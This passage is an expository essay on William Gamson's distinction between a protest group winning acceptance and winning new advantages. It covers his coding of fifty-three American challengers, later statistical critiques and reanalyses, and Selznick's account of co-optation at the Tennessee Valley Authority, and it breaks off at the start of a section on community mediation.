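# Acceptance and Policy Gains: Telling a Seat at the Table from a Binding Result

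## What is the difference between being accepted and winning?

A protest group can win acceptance, new advantages, or both. The American sociologist William Gamson drew this distinction in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of groups that had tried to change American society between 1800 and 1945. A group wins acceptance when the officials or managers it has been fighting start to treat it as a body with a right to speak. New advantages are the things the group set out to get, such as higher wages, the repeal of a law or cleaner air. Gamson called acceptance without new advantages co-optation. Giugni (2008), in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, calls the distinction perhaps the best known of the many ways to classify the political results of protest.

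In an invented case, an airport authority lets cargo planes land all night. People who live under the approach path form a group, collect signatures, block the terminal road one Saturday and demand that landings stop between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. The authority sets up a noise advisory committee and gives the group's chair a place on it. Two years later, she has attended fourteen meetings and commented on three drafts of a noise strategy. The authority's director takes her calls and local reporters ring her first about noise stories, but planes still land all night under the same rules.

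The chair of a campaign group can fairly say it has made progress, because the authority now answers its letters. A neighbour who still wakes at three every night can just as fairly say that nothing has changed. The chair is talking about acceptance and the neighbour about policy results, so any account of what the campaign achieved needs to include both.

The residents' group is a challenger, meaning an organised group without routine political influence that mobilises people to change what an authority does. In *Social Movements*, McAdam, McCarthy and Zald attribute this exclusion to strong opposition from most of the groups that already have influence. They describe protest as "politics by other means", often the only means a weak group has. An airline that sends its usual lobbyist to argue for lower landing fees is not a challenger, however hard it pushes, because it already has routine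 influence.

The antagonist is the body whose conduct the challenger wants to change, here the airport authority. It need not be part of the state. Amenta (2024), in *Message from the Chair*, counts businesses, universities, churches and the media among the targets of social movements, and his examples include the Democratic Party's carbon goals and animal testing at the Body Shop, a cosmetics chain. He adds that these bodies respond to different kinds of pressure, so a tactic that works on a party may not work on a church.

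The constituency is the people the challenger speaks for. Suppose forty thousand people live under the approach path and three hundred of them pay dues to the group. Most of the constituency never joined, had no say in choosing the chair and may not know her name. Stopping the night flights would help all forty thousand sleep better, while a seat offered by the authority would go to one person.

### The argument about an open system

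Gamson was taking part in a dispute about American democracy. The leading theory of power among American political scientists was pluralism, and *Neo-Pluralism* (Manley, 1983) sets out its main claims. Pluralists hold that power in the United States lies with many competing elites, and that those with influence in one field of policy mostly lack it in others. People have very unequal shares of money, time, votes and connections, but the same people are not ahead or behind in all of them, and no single resource brings excessive power. Most important for Gamson's purposes, the system is reasonably open to any interest whose supporters feel strongly enough to mobilise.

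The political scientist Robert Dahl did more than almost anyone to build this theory. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), he wrote that "any active and legitimate group" could very probably make itself heard "effectively" at some point before officials settled a matter. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, points out that Dahl makes this claim three times in the book and interprets it as approval, although Dahl said he was not judging whether the system was desirable. By 1967, in the textbook *Pluralist Democracy in the United States*, Dahl was openly crediting the system with taming power, keeping coercion low, winning citizens' consent in the long run, and settling conflicts peacefully, to the advantage of most of the parties involved. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, names this textbook in particular as the object of Gamson's critique.

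If the system is that open, it is hard to explain why people protest instead of using ordinary channels. In the 1950s and early 1960s, many sociologists answered that protest was not really politics. Giugni recounts that they saw movements as irrational and dysfunctional, a symptom of the strain that rapid social change puts on people, so they studied why crowds gather and took little interest in what the crowds gained. This view is compatible with the belief that the system is open, though neither strictly requires the other. Protest is much easier to understand for someone who thinks the system is closed.

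Pluralists had been arguing for years with elite theorists, who saw a single ruling minority, and with Marxists, who saw a ruling class. Much of that argument concerned the people at the top, but Gamson studied the people trying to get in. Established lobbies cannot show whether a political system is open, because they are all already inside it. So Gamson collected fifty-three groups that had begun outside, including failed ones that hardly anyone remembers, and followed each through its career. He called his first chapter "The permeability of the political arena" and a later one "The limits of pluralism".

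The theory Gamson was testing later changed. A year after Gamson's book came out, Dahl and his frequent co-author Charles Lindblom wrote that the usual picture of competition among interest groups was "seriously in error" because it left out the privileged position of business. Manley, who preferred class analysis and so had good reason to emphasize such admissions, treats that essay as a turning point, though he also complains that the two men kept most of the old theory alongside the new criticisms. Gamson was therefore challenging the earlier pluralism, and it would be unfair to treat it as Dahl's permanent view.

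In the earlier claim, Dahl promised a hearing only to groups that are "active and legitimate", so much depends on who decides which groups are legitimate. If officials decide, the claim comes close to saying that officials listen to the groups they are willing to listen to. Dahl may well have meant something less circular, but a researcher who takes legitimacy as given will never find out how groups gain it, or which ones never do. Gamson treated legitimacy as one of the things a group could win or fail to win.

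### Two definitions and four outcomes

Gamson's first kind of success, as quoted by Giugni, is a group's acceptance by its antagonists as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". If the airport authority refuses to deal with the residents' group, the group lacks acceptance in this sense, even if newspapers and half the city council support it. Later summaries sometimes refer to acceptance by "political authorities", but Gamson's wording also covers acceptance by a company.

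Acceptance has two parts, recognizing a group's interests as legitimate and recognizing the group as their representative, and an antagonist can grant one without the other. The airport authority might concede that people under the approach path have a real grievance but deny that this group speaks for them, perhaps because it would rather talk to a quieter residents' association that it already funds.

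Tying acceptance to a particular antagonist also helps because protesters are often not outsiders in any general sense. Goldstone (2004), in *More social movements or fewer?*, notes that neither environmentalists nor opponents of abortion ever lacked formal political rights, and that both mixed protest with party politics from the start. If the chair of the residents' group were a city councillor, she would be an insider at city hall but a challenger at the airport, and only the airport's treatment of her group would bear on whether the airport had accepted it.

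Gamson's second kind of success occurs when "the group's beneficiary gains new advantages during the challenge and its aftermath". The beneficiary is the constituency, so in a campaign against airport noise, the gain has to reach the people living under the approach path. A grant towards the group's office or a salary for its chair does not count. The advantage also has to be new, so an authority reissuing its old noise limits under a different title does not count either.

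The last few words of the definition specify when the gain must arrive, but not what must cause it. Suppose the cargo airline went bankrupt halfway through the campaign and the night flights ended. The residents would have a new advantage during the challenge, which meets the definition. Whether the group helped bring it about is a separate question, and often hard to answer.

Gamson crossed the two kinds of success and gave each combination a name.

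| | The constituency gains new advantages | The constituency gains none |
|---|---|---|
| **The antagonist accepts the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **The antagonist does not accept the group** | Preemption | Collapse |

The airport campaign could have ended in any of these cells. In a full response, the authority gives the group a seat and bans landings between eleven and six. In a preemption, the authority refuses to meet the group and calls its members cranks, but moves the cargo flights to the daytime anyway. Co-optation is the outcome described above, where there were fourteen meetings and the timetable did not change. In a collapse, the authority ignores the group, the flights continue, and the members drift away.

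Preemption is a defeat for the group as an organisation, but it gives the constituency what it wanted. Anyone who lives under the approach path and cares mainly about sleep should clearly prefer it to co-optation. The chair might hesitate, because preemption leaves her with no seat, no calls from the director and perhaps no group to lead. In the other two cells, the chair and her neighbours do well or badly together. Under preemption and co-optation their interests differ, which is a good reason to be careful about whom to ask when judging how a campaign went.

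"Co-optation" also has an older meaning, the process by which an authority absorbs a challenger or its leaders and so weakens or redirects the challenge. In Gamson's table, the word refers only to the outcome. A group can be classed as co-opted even if nobody set out to tame it and its chair kept arguing just as hard throughout.

Many full responses would strongly support Dahl's pluralism. Many collapses would count against it, though less decisively than it might seem, because a group with few or feeble supporters should fail in an open system too. The mixed outcomes are harder to interpret. If co-optation were common, groups would be gaining acceptance, and the dispute would shift to whether anyone had heard them "effectively", as Dahl put it. If preemption were common, the government would be responding to discontent without accepting the organisations that voiced it, which would give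 some support to both pluralists and their critics. Timing also matters because, as McAdam and colleagues stress, the same system can be receptive to a group in one decade and closed to it in another.

A researcher who counts all of these as "successes" loses most of the information. The four names later became famous, but according to Giugni, Gamson himself mostly analyzed the two underlying measures, acceptance and new advantages.

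### Why count a seat as a success at all?

Goldstone explains that Gamson counted acceptance as a success even for a group that had won none of its policy goals. Gamson wanted to know whether the political arena was open, so he had to count the groups that entered it. A group that officials once refused to meet and now consult has entered, whatever it gets afterwards.

For some challengers, recognition is a large part of the demand. A union that has just won the right to bargain for a factory's workers has not yet raised wages, but its members would not think they had lost. A seat at the table can also have practical value, since it can let a group see plans early and bargain over them. But this argument treats acceptance as a means to other gains, so its strength depends on how often those gains follow.

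Acceptance can be a poor measure of a challenger's success, because the antagonist decides whether to grant it and usually gives up less by doing so than by changing policy. For an airport authority, giving challengers a place on the noise committee requires only some staff time and refreshments, while banning night landings might lose it the cargo contract. An authority under pressure therefore has a motive to offer the seat in the hope of avoiding a ban. An observer who counts the seat as a win for the challenger may be miscounting the authority's most effective tactic for keeping the flights.

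Taking the seat may also change the group. Goldstone quotes the political scientist Mary Fainsod Katzenstein's observation that students of social movements "commonly associate institutionalization with demobilization", meaning that as a group settles into regular politics, its supporters tend to stop taking part. If blocking the road made the airport authority pay attention, a group that agrees to stop blocking roads in return for a committee seat gives up its leverage.

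Goldstone himself thinks this picture is mostly wrong. He argues that movements combine protest with conventional politics both before and after they gain access, and he points to the women's movements that arose over abortion and breast cancer long after women had the vote. Such cases weaken the fear that access always tames a movement. They also pose a problem for Gamson, because people who had won entry to the system evidently thought they still had much to fight for. But these cases concern voting rights and whole movements, in which new organisations can form when old ones go quiet. A single group with one seat on an advisory committee has no such replacements to rely on and could easily fare worse.

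## How did Gamson code fifty-three groups, and how far can the codes be trusted?

Gamson coded five of his fifty-three groups as winning acceptance without new advantages. That number is a starting point for estimating how often acceptance brings no gains, but it is small and depends on many decisions about which groups to study, how long to follow them and whose accounts of their gains to trust.

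### Finding the groups

Nobody kept a register of American protest groups, so Gamson compiled a list from historical accounts and drew his cases from it. Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*, a review of research for activists, describes the fifty-three as a random selection from hundreds of groups. The random draw was probably the best feature of the design, because most scholars choosing freely would pick the abolitionists, the suffragists and the big industrial unions. Those groups are famous largely because their causes won, so a study of them would probably find that protest works.

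*Three Perspectives on Three Books* (Williams, Gamson and Tilly, 1981) collects abstracts of more than a hundred articles and reviews that cited Gamson's study or either of two books by the sociologist Charles Tilly. In one of those articles, David Snyder, who studied collective violence, praised Gamson for producing an unbiased list of protest groups and thought his approach close to ideal.

Calling the sample "unbiased" is too generous, because a random sample is only as representative as the list it is drawn from. A group that met for a few months, published nothing and alarmed no one is unlikely to appear in any history book. Since such groups seldom won anything, Gamson's success rate is probably too high for American protest groups as a whole. This weakens his evidence on whether the political system was open. It affects his comparison between accepted groups and the rest less, although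 the missing groups would mostly have been collapses.

Gamson relied on historians' work wherever he could and went to original documents only as a last resort. To compare such different groups, he wrote, he had "ripped each from its historical context" and ignored a thousand details peculiar to each challenge. Snyder praised the study but doubted the reliability of some of the historical accounts and wanted information about each group at regular intervals. Historians rarely supply this. They write a lot about the year of a big strike but very little about the four years after it, when a concession may have taken hold or lapsed.

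### Turning a history into codes

Gamson's coders treated a challenge as over when the group disbanded, when it stopped recruiting and campaigning for several years, or when its main antagonists accepted it. Acceptance therefore counted as a result and also ended the challenge. If the residents' group in the airport example joined the noise committee in March, its challenge would end then, even if the chair kept arguing about night flights for another decade.

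They looked for four signs of acceptance. In the airport case, consultation would mean the authority asked for the group's views without being prompted. Negotiation would mean the authority bargained with the group as the residents' continuing representative. Formal recognition would be a written statement that the group spoke for the residents. Inclusion would mean group members held posts inside the authority while remaining in the group.

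These signs differ greatly in how much they commit the antagonist to doing. A company that recognises a union in writing will normally have to bargain with it over wages, but an authority that invites comments on a draft noise strategy can read them and carry on as before. A coder who can only choose between "accepted" and "not accepted" has to give the union and the residents the same code.

To code new advantages, the coders drew on the judgments of historians, the group and its antagonists about whether the constituency had received what the group wanted for it. All of these witnesses have reasons to slant their accounts. Leaders may announce a victory to keep up morale, or deny one to keep members angry. An antagonist may describe a real concession as trivial to avoid encouraging the next group. Where the witnesses agreed, the code is fairly reliable. But Giugni reports that a 1983 study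 by Webb and colleagues listed common complaints about the book, including Gamson's failure to separate objective success from people's perception of it.

Gamson counted a gain if it came during the challenge or within fifteen years after the challenge ended. He needed some limit, because over a long enough period almost every old demand either becomes law or stops making sense. But nothing about protest requires that limit to be fifteen years.

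### Twenty-five accepted groups

Charles Ragin, the sociologist who developed qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), later worked with the same codes. QCA treats each case as a combination of traits. His teaching notes, *The Three Phases of Comparative Research Using QCA*, sort the fifty-three groups by five yes-or-no traits, including acceptance, and give the number in each combination that won new advantages. Adding up the rows produces the four cells of Gamson's typology.

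| Outcome | Accepted? | New advantages? | Groups | Share of all 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | 20 | 38% |
| Preemption | No | Yes | 6 | 11% |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | 5 | 9% |
| Collapse | No | No | 22 | 42% |

Twenty-six of the fifty-three groups, or 49 per cent, won new advantages, and Fuller gives the same success rate. Twenty-five groups won acceptance, and twenty of those (80 per cent) also won new advantages. Of the twenty-eight groups that never won acceptance, six (21 per cent) won new advantages.

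The difference in gains between accepted and unaccepted groups would remain even after a good deal of miscoding, but the rate of co-optation is sensitive to a few errors. If a historian went back to the archives and found that two of the five co-opted groups had won something substantial, the share of accepted groups left without gains would drop from 20 per cent to 12. If the historian found instead that two of the full responses had been empty promises, the share would rise to 28 per cent. Changing two codes out of fifty-three can therefore raise or lower the apparent rate of co-optation by two-fifths, while the rate of gains among accepted groups stays between 72 and 88 per cent, still far above the 21 per cent among unaccepted groups.

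Chance adds to the uncertainty even if every code is right. If the twenty-five accepted groups were independent random draws from a larger population, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share without gains would run from about 9 to about 39 per cent. An activist deciding whether to accept a seat would probably act differently if the share were 9 per cent than if it were 39 per cent.

Ragin identifies the groups by their traits, not by name. Three of the five co-opted groups had the same traits. They were bureaucratic, which in Gamson's scheme meant roughly that they had a written constitution, a membership list and several layers of organisation. They represented people outside the lower social strata, had no help from outsiders and did not want to replace their antagonist. A fourth differed only in representing people from the lower strata. The fifth was not bureaucratic, had outside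 help and wanted to replace its antagonist, so it is strange that the antagonist accepted it.

The airport group fits the first profile fairly well. It has officers, minutes and a list of dues-payers, its members own houses, no party or union has taken up its cause, and it wants the flights moved rather than the authority abolished. In Gamson's sample, four groups with those traits won acceptance, but only one of them won new advantages. Among otherwise similar accepted groups with a lower-strata constituency, six out of seven did. Officials may have found respectable, well-organised groups without allies easy to talk to and equally easy to refuse. That explanation is a guess from four cases, so it gives the residents' group little reason to change course.

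### What Gamson concluded from the codes

Gamson cared more about why groups succeeded than about how many did. Giugni's *Was It Worth the Effort?* (1998) summarises his answers. Groups with a single issue did better than groups with several. So did groups that offered selective incentives, meaning benefits only for members, such as insurance or strike pay. Successful groups tended to be bureaucratic and centralised and to avoid splitting into factions. Whether a group was active in quiet or turbulent times made little difference, though political crises seemed to affect the results.

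Gamson's finding about violence drew the most attention, and its later history is a good reason for caution about his other findings. Fewer than 30 per cent of the groups, so fifteen at most, had any violent encounters. Gamson divided these into groups that fought, which did slightly better than average, and groups that only suffered attacks, all of which failed.

Other scholars soon cited this as evidence that violence works. Gamson complained in his 1981 essay with Williams and colleagues that he had explicitly refused to draw that conclusion. Violence was a central strategy for no more than one or two of the groups. He thought groups turned to violence when they were confident and gaining ground, so their growing strength could explain both the violence and the success. In his introduction to the same paper, Tilly warned that the way sociologists cite research can turn fragile findings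 into accepted facts.

Other evidence is mixed too. Snyder and William Kelly reanalyzed Gamson's data, allowing for several influences at once, and their results supported his original finding. But when they examined six thousand Italian strikes from 1878 to 1903, they found that violent strikes were more likely to fail. Both results could be correct, because an Italian strike is quite different from a decades-long American campaign. Still, fifteen groups split into two kinds are too few to support much of a general rule about violence.

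Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward attacked Gamson's finding about organisation. Giugni recounts their view that poor people's movements have a chance of success to the extent that they avoid building strong organisations. They based this view, nearly the reverse of Gamson's, on the history of particular movements rather than on a random sample.

### Partial gains and the fifteen-year window

As Fuller reads Gamson, a group succeeded if it achieved most or all of the new advantages it sought. This standard can obscure substantial gains when a group's demands are large. The Townsend movement of the 1930s demanded $200 a month for every American aged sixty or over. Congress never passed that plan, but in 1935 it passed the Social Security Act, which set up old-age pensions on a much smaller scale. The movement failed to win what it demanded, but old people gained a great deal compared with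 their position in 1933, whoever deserves the credit.

The same problem can make modest groups look effective. If the airport residents demand a complete night-time ban and get two quiet hours, a strict coder will record a failure. A neighbouring group that asked for one quiet hour and got it will count as a success, even though it won less. This could explain part of the advantage Gamson found for single-issue groups, since a group with one demand needs only one concession to get most of what it wanted.

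The length of the window also affects how many groups count as successes. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 5 per cent chance of a gain each year whatever it does. Its chance of at least one gain within *t* years is then 1 − 0.95^*t*, which is 54 per cent for fifteen years and 79 per cent for thirty. Doubling the window would therefore turn many failures into successes without any change in what the groups had done.

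Gamson's rule also gave longer-lived groups more time in which a gain could count. A group that disbanded after two years had seventeen years, while one that lasted forty years had fifty-five. Under the same 5 per cent assumption, the short-lived group has a 58 per cent chance of being recorded as a winner and the long-lived one a 94 per cent chance. Groups with constitutions, treasurers and layers of officers probably last longer than groups without them, so they could look more successful simply because coders counted their gains over a longer period.

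The better remedy is to record the date of each gain and compare the rates at which groups win, rather than shorten the window, which would penalise groups whose demands needed a constitutional amendment or a change of government. Goldstone later turned to the timing of success for much the same reason.

### Groups that wanted to replace their antagonist

Sixteen of the fifty-three groups had displacement as a primary goal, meaning they wanted to remove or replace their antagonist. A revolutionary party, for example, wants to replace the government, and some early labour organisations wanted workers to take over and run companies. Only one of the sixteen won new advantages.

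The failure of groups that want to abolish an institution is hardly surprising, but it is difficult to code. No employer is likely to recognise a group that wants to take away the company as a valid spokesman, and if the group succeeded completely, no antagonist would be left to accept it. Acceptance in Gamson's sense therefore fits these groups badly, because it suits groups that want something from an institution.

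These groups also strongly affect the totals, accounting for fourteen of the twenty-two collapses in Ragin's rows. Without them, thirty-seven groups remain, with nineteen full responses, six preemptions, four co-optations and eight collapses. The overall rate of new advantages rises from 49 to 68 per cent. Acceptance still goes with gains, but less strongly. Nineteen of the twenty-three accepted groups won new advantages (83 per cent), against six of the fourteen others (43 per cent). About half of the apparent advantage of acceptance over exclusion, measured as a ratio, came from including groups that were never going to win acceptance or gains.

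Whether to leave these groups out depends on the purpose. They belong in Gamson's sample because he was testing how open American politics was, and a system that reliably defeats everyone who wants to replace its rulers or owners is less open than one that does not. A pluralist could reply that no political system promises success to people who want to overthrow it. For a group deciding whether to accept a seat on a committee, the remaining thirty-seven groups are the better comparison.

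### The unions

Critics from Goldstone to Webb and colleagues objected to the large proportion of trade unions in the sample. Recognition by the antagonist is only a first step for most protest groups, but an employer that recognizes a union agrees to bargain over pay and hours, and a contract usually follows. A sample with many unions will therefore tend to show acceptance and new advantages together, even if the two rarely coincide for other groups.

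Ragin's rows do not show which groups were unions, but they allow a rough check, since one would expect an established union to be bureaucratic and have a lower-strata constituency. Of the twelve accepted groups with both traits, one gained acceptance without new advantages, compared with four of the other thirteen accepted groups (31 per cent).

Some of the twelve may not have been unions, and some of the thirteen may have been, so a proper list of the unions could change these figures. Even so, the well-known 80 per cent is probably a poor guide for a group whose seat carries no right to bargain. The 31 per cent is closer to the airport residents' situation, though it is a very rough estimate because it is based on only thirteen cases.

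### Cases that are not independent

In a 1978 review essay, the sociologist Morris Zelditch called Gamson's book bold, exciting and important, but he also raised four problems that Giugni treats as the main ones. One was that a group's success may have depended on what had happened to another group.

The unions also show how groups' outcomes can be connected. In 1935 the National Labor Relations Act gave most private-sector workers in the United States a legal right to organise and obliged their employers to bargain with the unions they chose. The same new law protected any unions in the sample that were organising at the time. A coder following Gamson's rules would record several separate victories, even though they shared an important cause. Connections between groups can also make their outcomes differ. A city that has just made an expensive settlement with one group may have no money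 left for the next, or may prefer a moderate group because a radical one is blocking the road.

The fifty-three groups therefore carry less information than fifty-three independent experiments would. The interval of 9 to 39 per cent given above assumes independence, so the correct interval is probably even wider.

### Gains without proof of cause

Gamson's code for new advantages, like his definition, required no proof that the group had caused them. This is defensible as a first step, because coders can agree that a wage rose far more easily than they can agree why. As a result, though, "success" in his tables may include groups that forced a concession, groups that helped a little, and groups that had no effect but were active when prices changed.

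Gamson then compared groups with different tactics and organisations to see which features went with success, which raises the question of causation again. Zelditch objected that results depend on outside forces as well as on a group's own features, and that the two can interact. A strike that wins during a labour shortage might have failed without one, even with the same leaders and tactics.

He also complained that Gamson did not distinguish between mobilisation by challengers and mobilisation by groups already inside the political system. The distinction matters for the argument with the pluralists because a 49 per cent success rate for outsiders is evidence of a closed system if established lobbies nearly always win, but not if they also lose about half of their battles. A sample made up entirely of challengers cannot show which is true.

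Giugni shows that the problem is hard to solve even with much better records. In 1995 the oil company Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea installation, and Greenpeace called for a boycott. Sales fell, especially in Germany, and Shell dropped the plan. Giugni points out that even in a case that looks this clear-cut, one cannot rule out in advance that a third party, such as a member of the political elite, brought about the reversal. Gamson's coders faced the same difficulty with groups that had been defunct for a century.

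### Goldstone's challenge

Jack Goldstone published the most serious critique of Gamson's findings in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1980. He criticised the choice of cases and the measures of success, proposed changes to the sample and reanalysed the data. Giugni reports that Goldstone found a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on whether it succeeded.

Goldstone also examined when groups succeeded, using a stochastic model, which treats success as having some probability of arriving at any given time. Suppose, as above, that a group's chance of success is the same each year. If good organisation raises that chance, a smaller share of well-organised groups than of other groups should still be waiting after ten or twenty years. Goldstone found that the timing of success was independent of organisation and tactics. He concluded that scholars should pay less attention to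 how groups mobilise resources and more to broad national crises, which make those in power ready to concede.

Gamson's own codes offer some support for this, at least on one of his central findings, that bureaucratic organisation helps groups win new advantages. In the full sample, fifteen of the twenty-four bureaucratic groups (63 per cent) won new advantages, compared with eleven of the twenty-nine others (38 per cent). But fifteen of the sixteen groups seeking displacement were not bureaucratic. Without those sixteen, the figures in Ragin's rows are fifteen of twenty-three for the bureaucratic groups (65 per cent) and ten of fourteen for the others (71 per cent), so the bureaucratic groups did slightly worse.

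Among the same thirty-seven groups, formal organisation was still associated with acceptance, though no longer with new advantages. Seventeen of the twenty-three bureaucratic groups won acceptance, or 74 per cent, compared with six of the fourteen others, or 43 per cent. The numbers are small, and a simple count doesn't account for centralisation, factions or the other factors Gamson measured. Even so, Goldstone's doubts look well founded for new advantages and less so for acceptance.

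Gamson replied in the same issue of the journal, and Steedly and Foley, who had already reanalysed the data, joined the exchange. Gamson discussed it the following year in the paper with Williams and colleagues, where he referred to himself in the third person. He wrote that Goldstone was worried about "unscientific" methods and missing statistical techniques, and that this concern with technique had made him lose sight of the broad theoretical argument and the actual historical cases. Gamson enjoyed the irony that he could now play the humanist among sociologists, when historians had largely ignored his book because it was so plainly not history.

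This defence has some merit, because recoding a group from failure to success requires knowing its history, and a model of waiting times is only as reliable as its dates. But the correlation between bureaucratic organisation and winning new advantages disappears when one leaves out the revolutionary groups. To claim that such organisation helps groups win, Gamson needed to answer that problem with data rather than a broad argument.

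To his credit, Gamson published the complete data on all fifty-three groups in the book, which let critics challenge his work. In the 1990 second edition, he added the reanalyses, including Goldstone's.

### The statistical reanalyses

Gamson mostly used simple tables that compared one feature of a group with one outcome. Zelditch criticised this, as did Webb and colleagues, because such tables cannot separate features that tend to occur together, such as displacement and bureaucracy. Zelditch also thought the measurement was primitive and the number of cases small, and Webb and colleagues added that a static design cannot follow the moves of a group and its antagonist over time.

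In 1979, Steedly and Foley addressed the problem of the simple tables with several multivariate techniques, including multiple regression, which estimates the contribution of each feature while holding the others fixed. Giugni lists the features they found associated with success, in order of importance: not seeking displacement, having more allies, avoiding factions, having specific and limited goals, and being willing to use sanctions against the antagonist. They also developed equations for predicting success, but fifty-three cases were few for this purpose. A regression with many variables and few cases can fit the quirks of its sample closely and still predict badly for the next group.

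In 1981, Mirowsky and Ross asked whether a protest group's success depended mainly on the group itself, on third parties who helped or hindered it, or on the wider situation. They used path analysis, which traces direct and indirect effects through an assumed chain of causes, and found that factors under the group's control mattered most, above all its beliefs and goals.

This seems to support Gamson over Goldstone, but much depends on what "control" means. Displacement is a goal that some groups choose, but a revolutionary party cannot drop it as a union might drop a tactic. If displacement accounts for much of the result, the practical advice would be to pursue a different goal, which would help few revolutionaries.

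The low ranking of third parties is also debatable. In Ragin's rows, all thirteen groups that had outside help and did not seek displacement won new advantages, compared with twelve of the twenty-four that had no outside help and did not seek displacement. Outsiders may prefer to back likely winners, so the help need not have caused the gains. Still, the pattern casts some doubt on ranking third parties well below beliefs, and it is prominent in Ragin's own set-based reanalysis.

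Frey, Dietz and Kalof most directly addressed the dispute over the sample. In 1992 they ran their analysis on Gamson's original data, a version with Goldstone's suggested changes, and a third version with changes of their own. A finding that appears in only one version probably reflects a coding decision more than the history of protest. They found that the important conditions for winning new advantages were not seeking displacement and avoiding factions. They read this as support for Gamson's emphasis on groups' internal features, but they also accepted some of Goldstone's points and called for a model that combined strategy with the structural limits groups face.

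Across the reanalyses, the findings on displacement goals and factions are the most dependable. It remains unclear how far factions cause failure, because groups may also split when they are already losing. The claim that formal organisation brings gains has much weaker support.

Webb and colleagues collected new evidence instead of reanalysing Gamson's data. Their team, the Conflict Research Group of the European Consortium for Political Research, designed a study of 180 protest groups in six countries between 1960 and 1980 and followed conflicts as they developed. This addressed Gamson's static design and reliance on a single country, but the study covered a shorter period than his.

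Most of this work treated acceptance and new advantages as separate outcomes, or concentrated on the advantages, as Frey and his colleagues did. It made little use of the four-way typology, partly because so few groups had one outcome without the other. Forty-two of the fifty-three groups were full responses or collapses, which left five co-opted groups and six preempted ones, too few for a regression to show much.

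As a result, these studies do little to explain why some groups won acceptance without policy gains while others won policy gains without acceptance. The codes offer one hint, which is that four of the five co-opted groups were bureaucratic, compared with two of the six that won only policy gains. With eleven cases, that difference could easily be chance.

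## Is acceptance without gains the same thing as co-optation?

Acceptance without gains differs from co-optation in the word's older sense, the process of absorbing and weakening a challenger. Whether a group wins anything does not determine whether this happens to it. Gamson's five co-opted groups may therefore include some that kept fighting as hard as before, and his other forty-eight may include some that an authority quietly absorbed and weakened.

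### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The American sociologist Philip Selznick made co-optation a standard idea in the study of organisations with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his book on the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created this federal agency in 1933 to control floods on the Tennessee River, generate electricity and help develop one of the poorest regions in the country. Its leaders promised a "grass roots" policy of working through the valley's own institutions instead of giving orders from Washington.

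Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes Selznick's definition of co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure of an organization" to avert a threat to the organisation's stability or existence. This definition includes a motive, which Gamson's does not, but it does not specify whether the people brought in get what they wanted.

In Selznick's scheme, an organisation using formal co-optation shares the appearance or the burdens of power. According to Betz, organisations do this when they need to establish that their authority is legitimate or to make themselves accessible to the public they deal with. At the TVA, farmers who tried out the agency's fertiliser joined local associations, which took on some of the administrative work while officials kept most of the decisions. The noise committee in the airport example would also be formal co-optation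 if the authority set it up to calm the residents. The chair reads drafts and explains delays to her neighbours, but the authority still sets the timetable.

In informal co-optation, an organisation shares actual power. It lets particular powerful groups influence its policy because they could otherwise block its work. It usually does not announce this, because a public agency would damage its standing by admitting that it takes direction from a private interest.

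Selznick found this second kind in the TVA's farm programme. The agency ran the programme through the state agricultural colleges, whose agents advised farmers in each county. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. The partnership gave the TVA strong local allies, who helped protect its electricity business from its enemies. In exchange, the agency's agricultural staff largely adopted the colleges' outlook. The TVA sided with the colleges against other federal agencies, including one that helped tenants and poor farmers, and it retreated from a plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

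Selznick, as Betz quotes him, wrote that the agency had to adapt "not so much to the people in general" as to the institutions that could help or block it. It then became convenient to treat those institutions as if they were the people. The Farm Bureau's friends were therefore speaking for tenant farmers in the valley, who might not have known it.

The TVA case fits badly with Gamson's use of "co-optation." The agency absorbed the farm interests, and they won a great deal, because it gave them influence over policy in exchange for their support. Gamson would not have counted the Farm Bureau as a challenger, since it already had routine influence. But if a challenger became strong enough to get the same treatment, and its constituency benefited, his coders would have recorded a full response. Gamson's category can overlap with formal co-optation, where the newcomers get a title and some routine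 tasks, but it excludes informal co-optation that benefits the challenger's constituency.

Some later writers use "co-optation" more narrowly than Selznick did. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) describes it as a pernicious method by which leaders invite others to share power while trying to reproduce entrenched power. This description fits the noise committee well, but it fits the TVA only if the entrenched power is that of the valley's farm elite, because the agency itself made concessions.

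Selznick's account of the TVA is also open to dispute. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the agency's creation and early years, puts more weight on conflicts within the New Deal and on ruthless domination. On that view, some of what Selznick saw as an organisation adapting to its surroundings may have been one faction beating another. However, his point about who benefits has support beyond the TVA. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* analyses five years of performance data from 500 organisations and concludes that members of an organisation's network can bias its work towards its more advantaged clients. It does not show that those members had ever threatened anyone, so it supports Selznick on the effects of such partnerships more than on their cause.

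Selznick later studied the danger from the other side in *The Organizational Weapon*, which examined Communist parties whose members joined other organisations to steer them. According to Betz, a party that kept to itself had no influence, while one that mixed too freely risked being absorbed by the groups it had entered. A member placed in a trade union, for example, might start putting the union first. Any challenger that accepts a seat runs a milder version of this risk. The Communist parties responded with strict discipline and constant indoctrination, which a residents' group would find hard to impose on volunteers.

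### Community mediation and the courts

Co-optation at the TVA was a bargain between organisations that both had something to trade. A weaker partner can lose its purpose gradually, through a series of reasonable decisions. Coy and Hedeen (2005), in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation*, studied this in the American community mediation movement, which began in the late 1970s. A mediator helps two people in a dispute reach their own agreement instead of having a judge impose one. The movement's founders thought the formal justice system was expensive, slow and unresponsive to people's and communities' needs. They also wanted to train local people, rely on volunteers, promote social justice and give communities control over settling their own conflicts.

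Over the next twenty-five years, the movement became more institutionalised and more involved with the courts. Coy and Hedeen conclude that the courts co-opted it to various degrees. They divide the process into four stages, each with several steps, and examine the decisions and dilemmas mediators faced in dealing with both the legal system and their communities.

The movement's aims help explain why this could happen without much open conflict. A court with a long backlog also wants disputes settled quickly and cheaply, so it can welcome that aim, but local control is much harder to welcome because it means giving up authority.

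An invented mediation centre shows how the two halves could come apart:

1. Volunteers open the centre in a church hall, train their neighbours as mediators and take any quarrel that people bring them.
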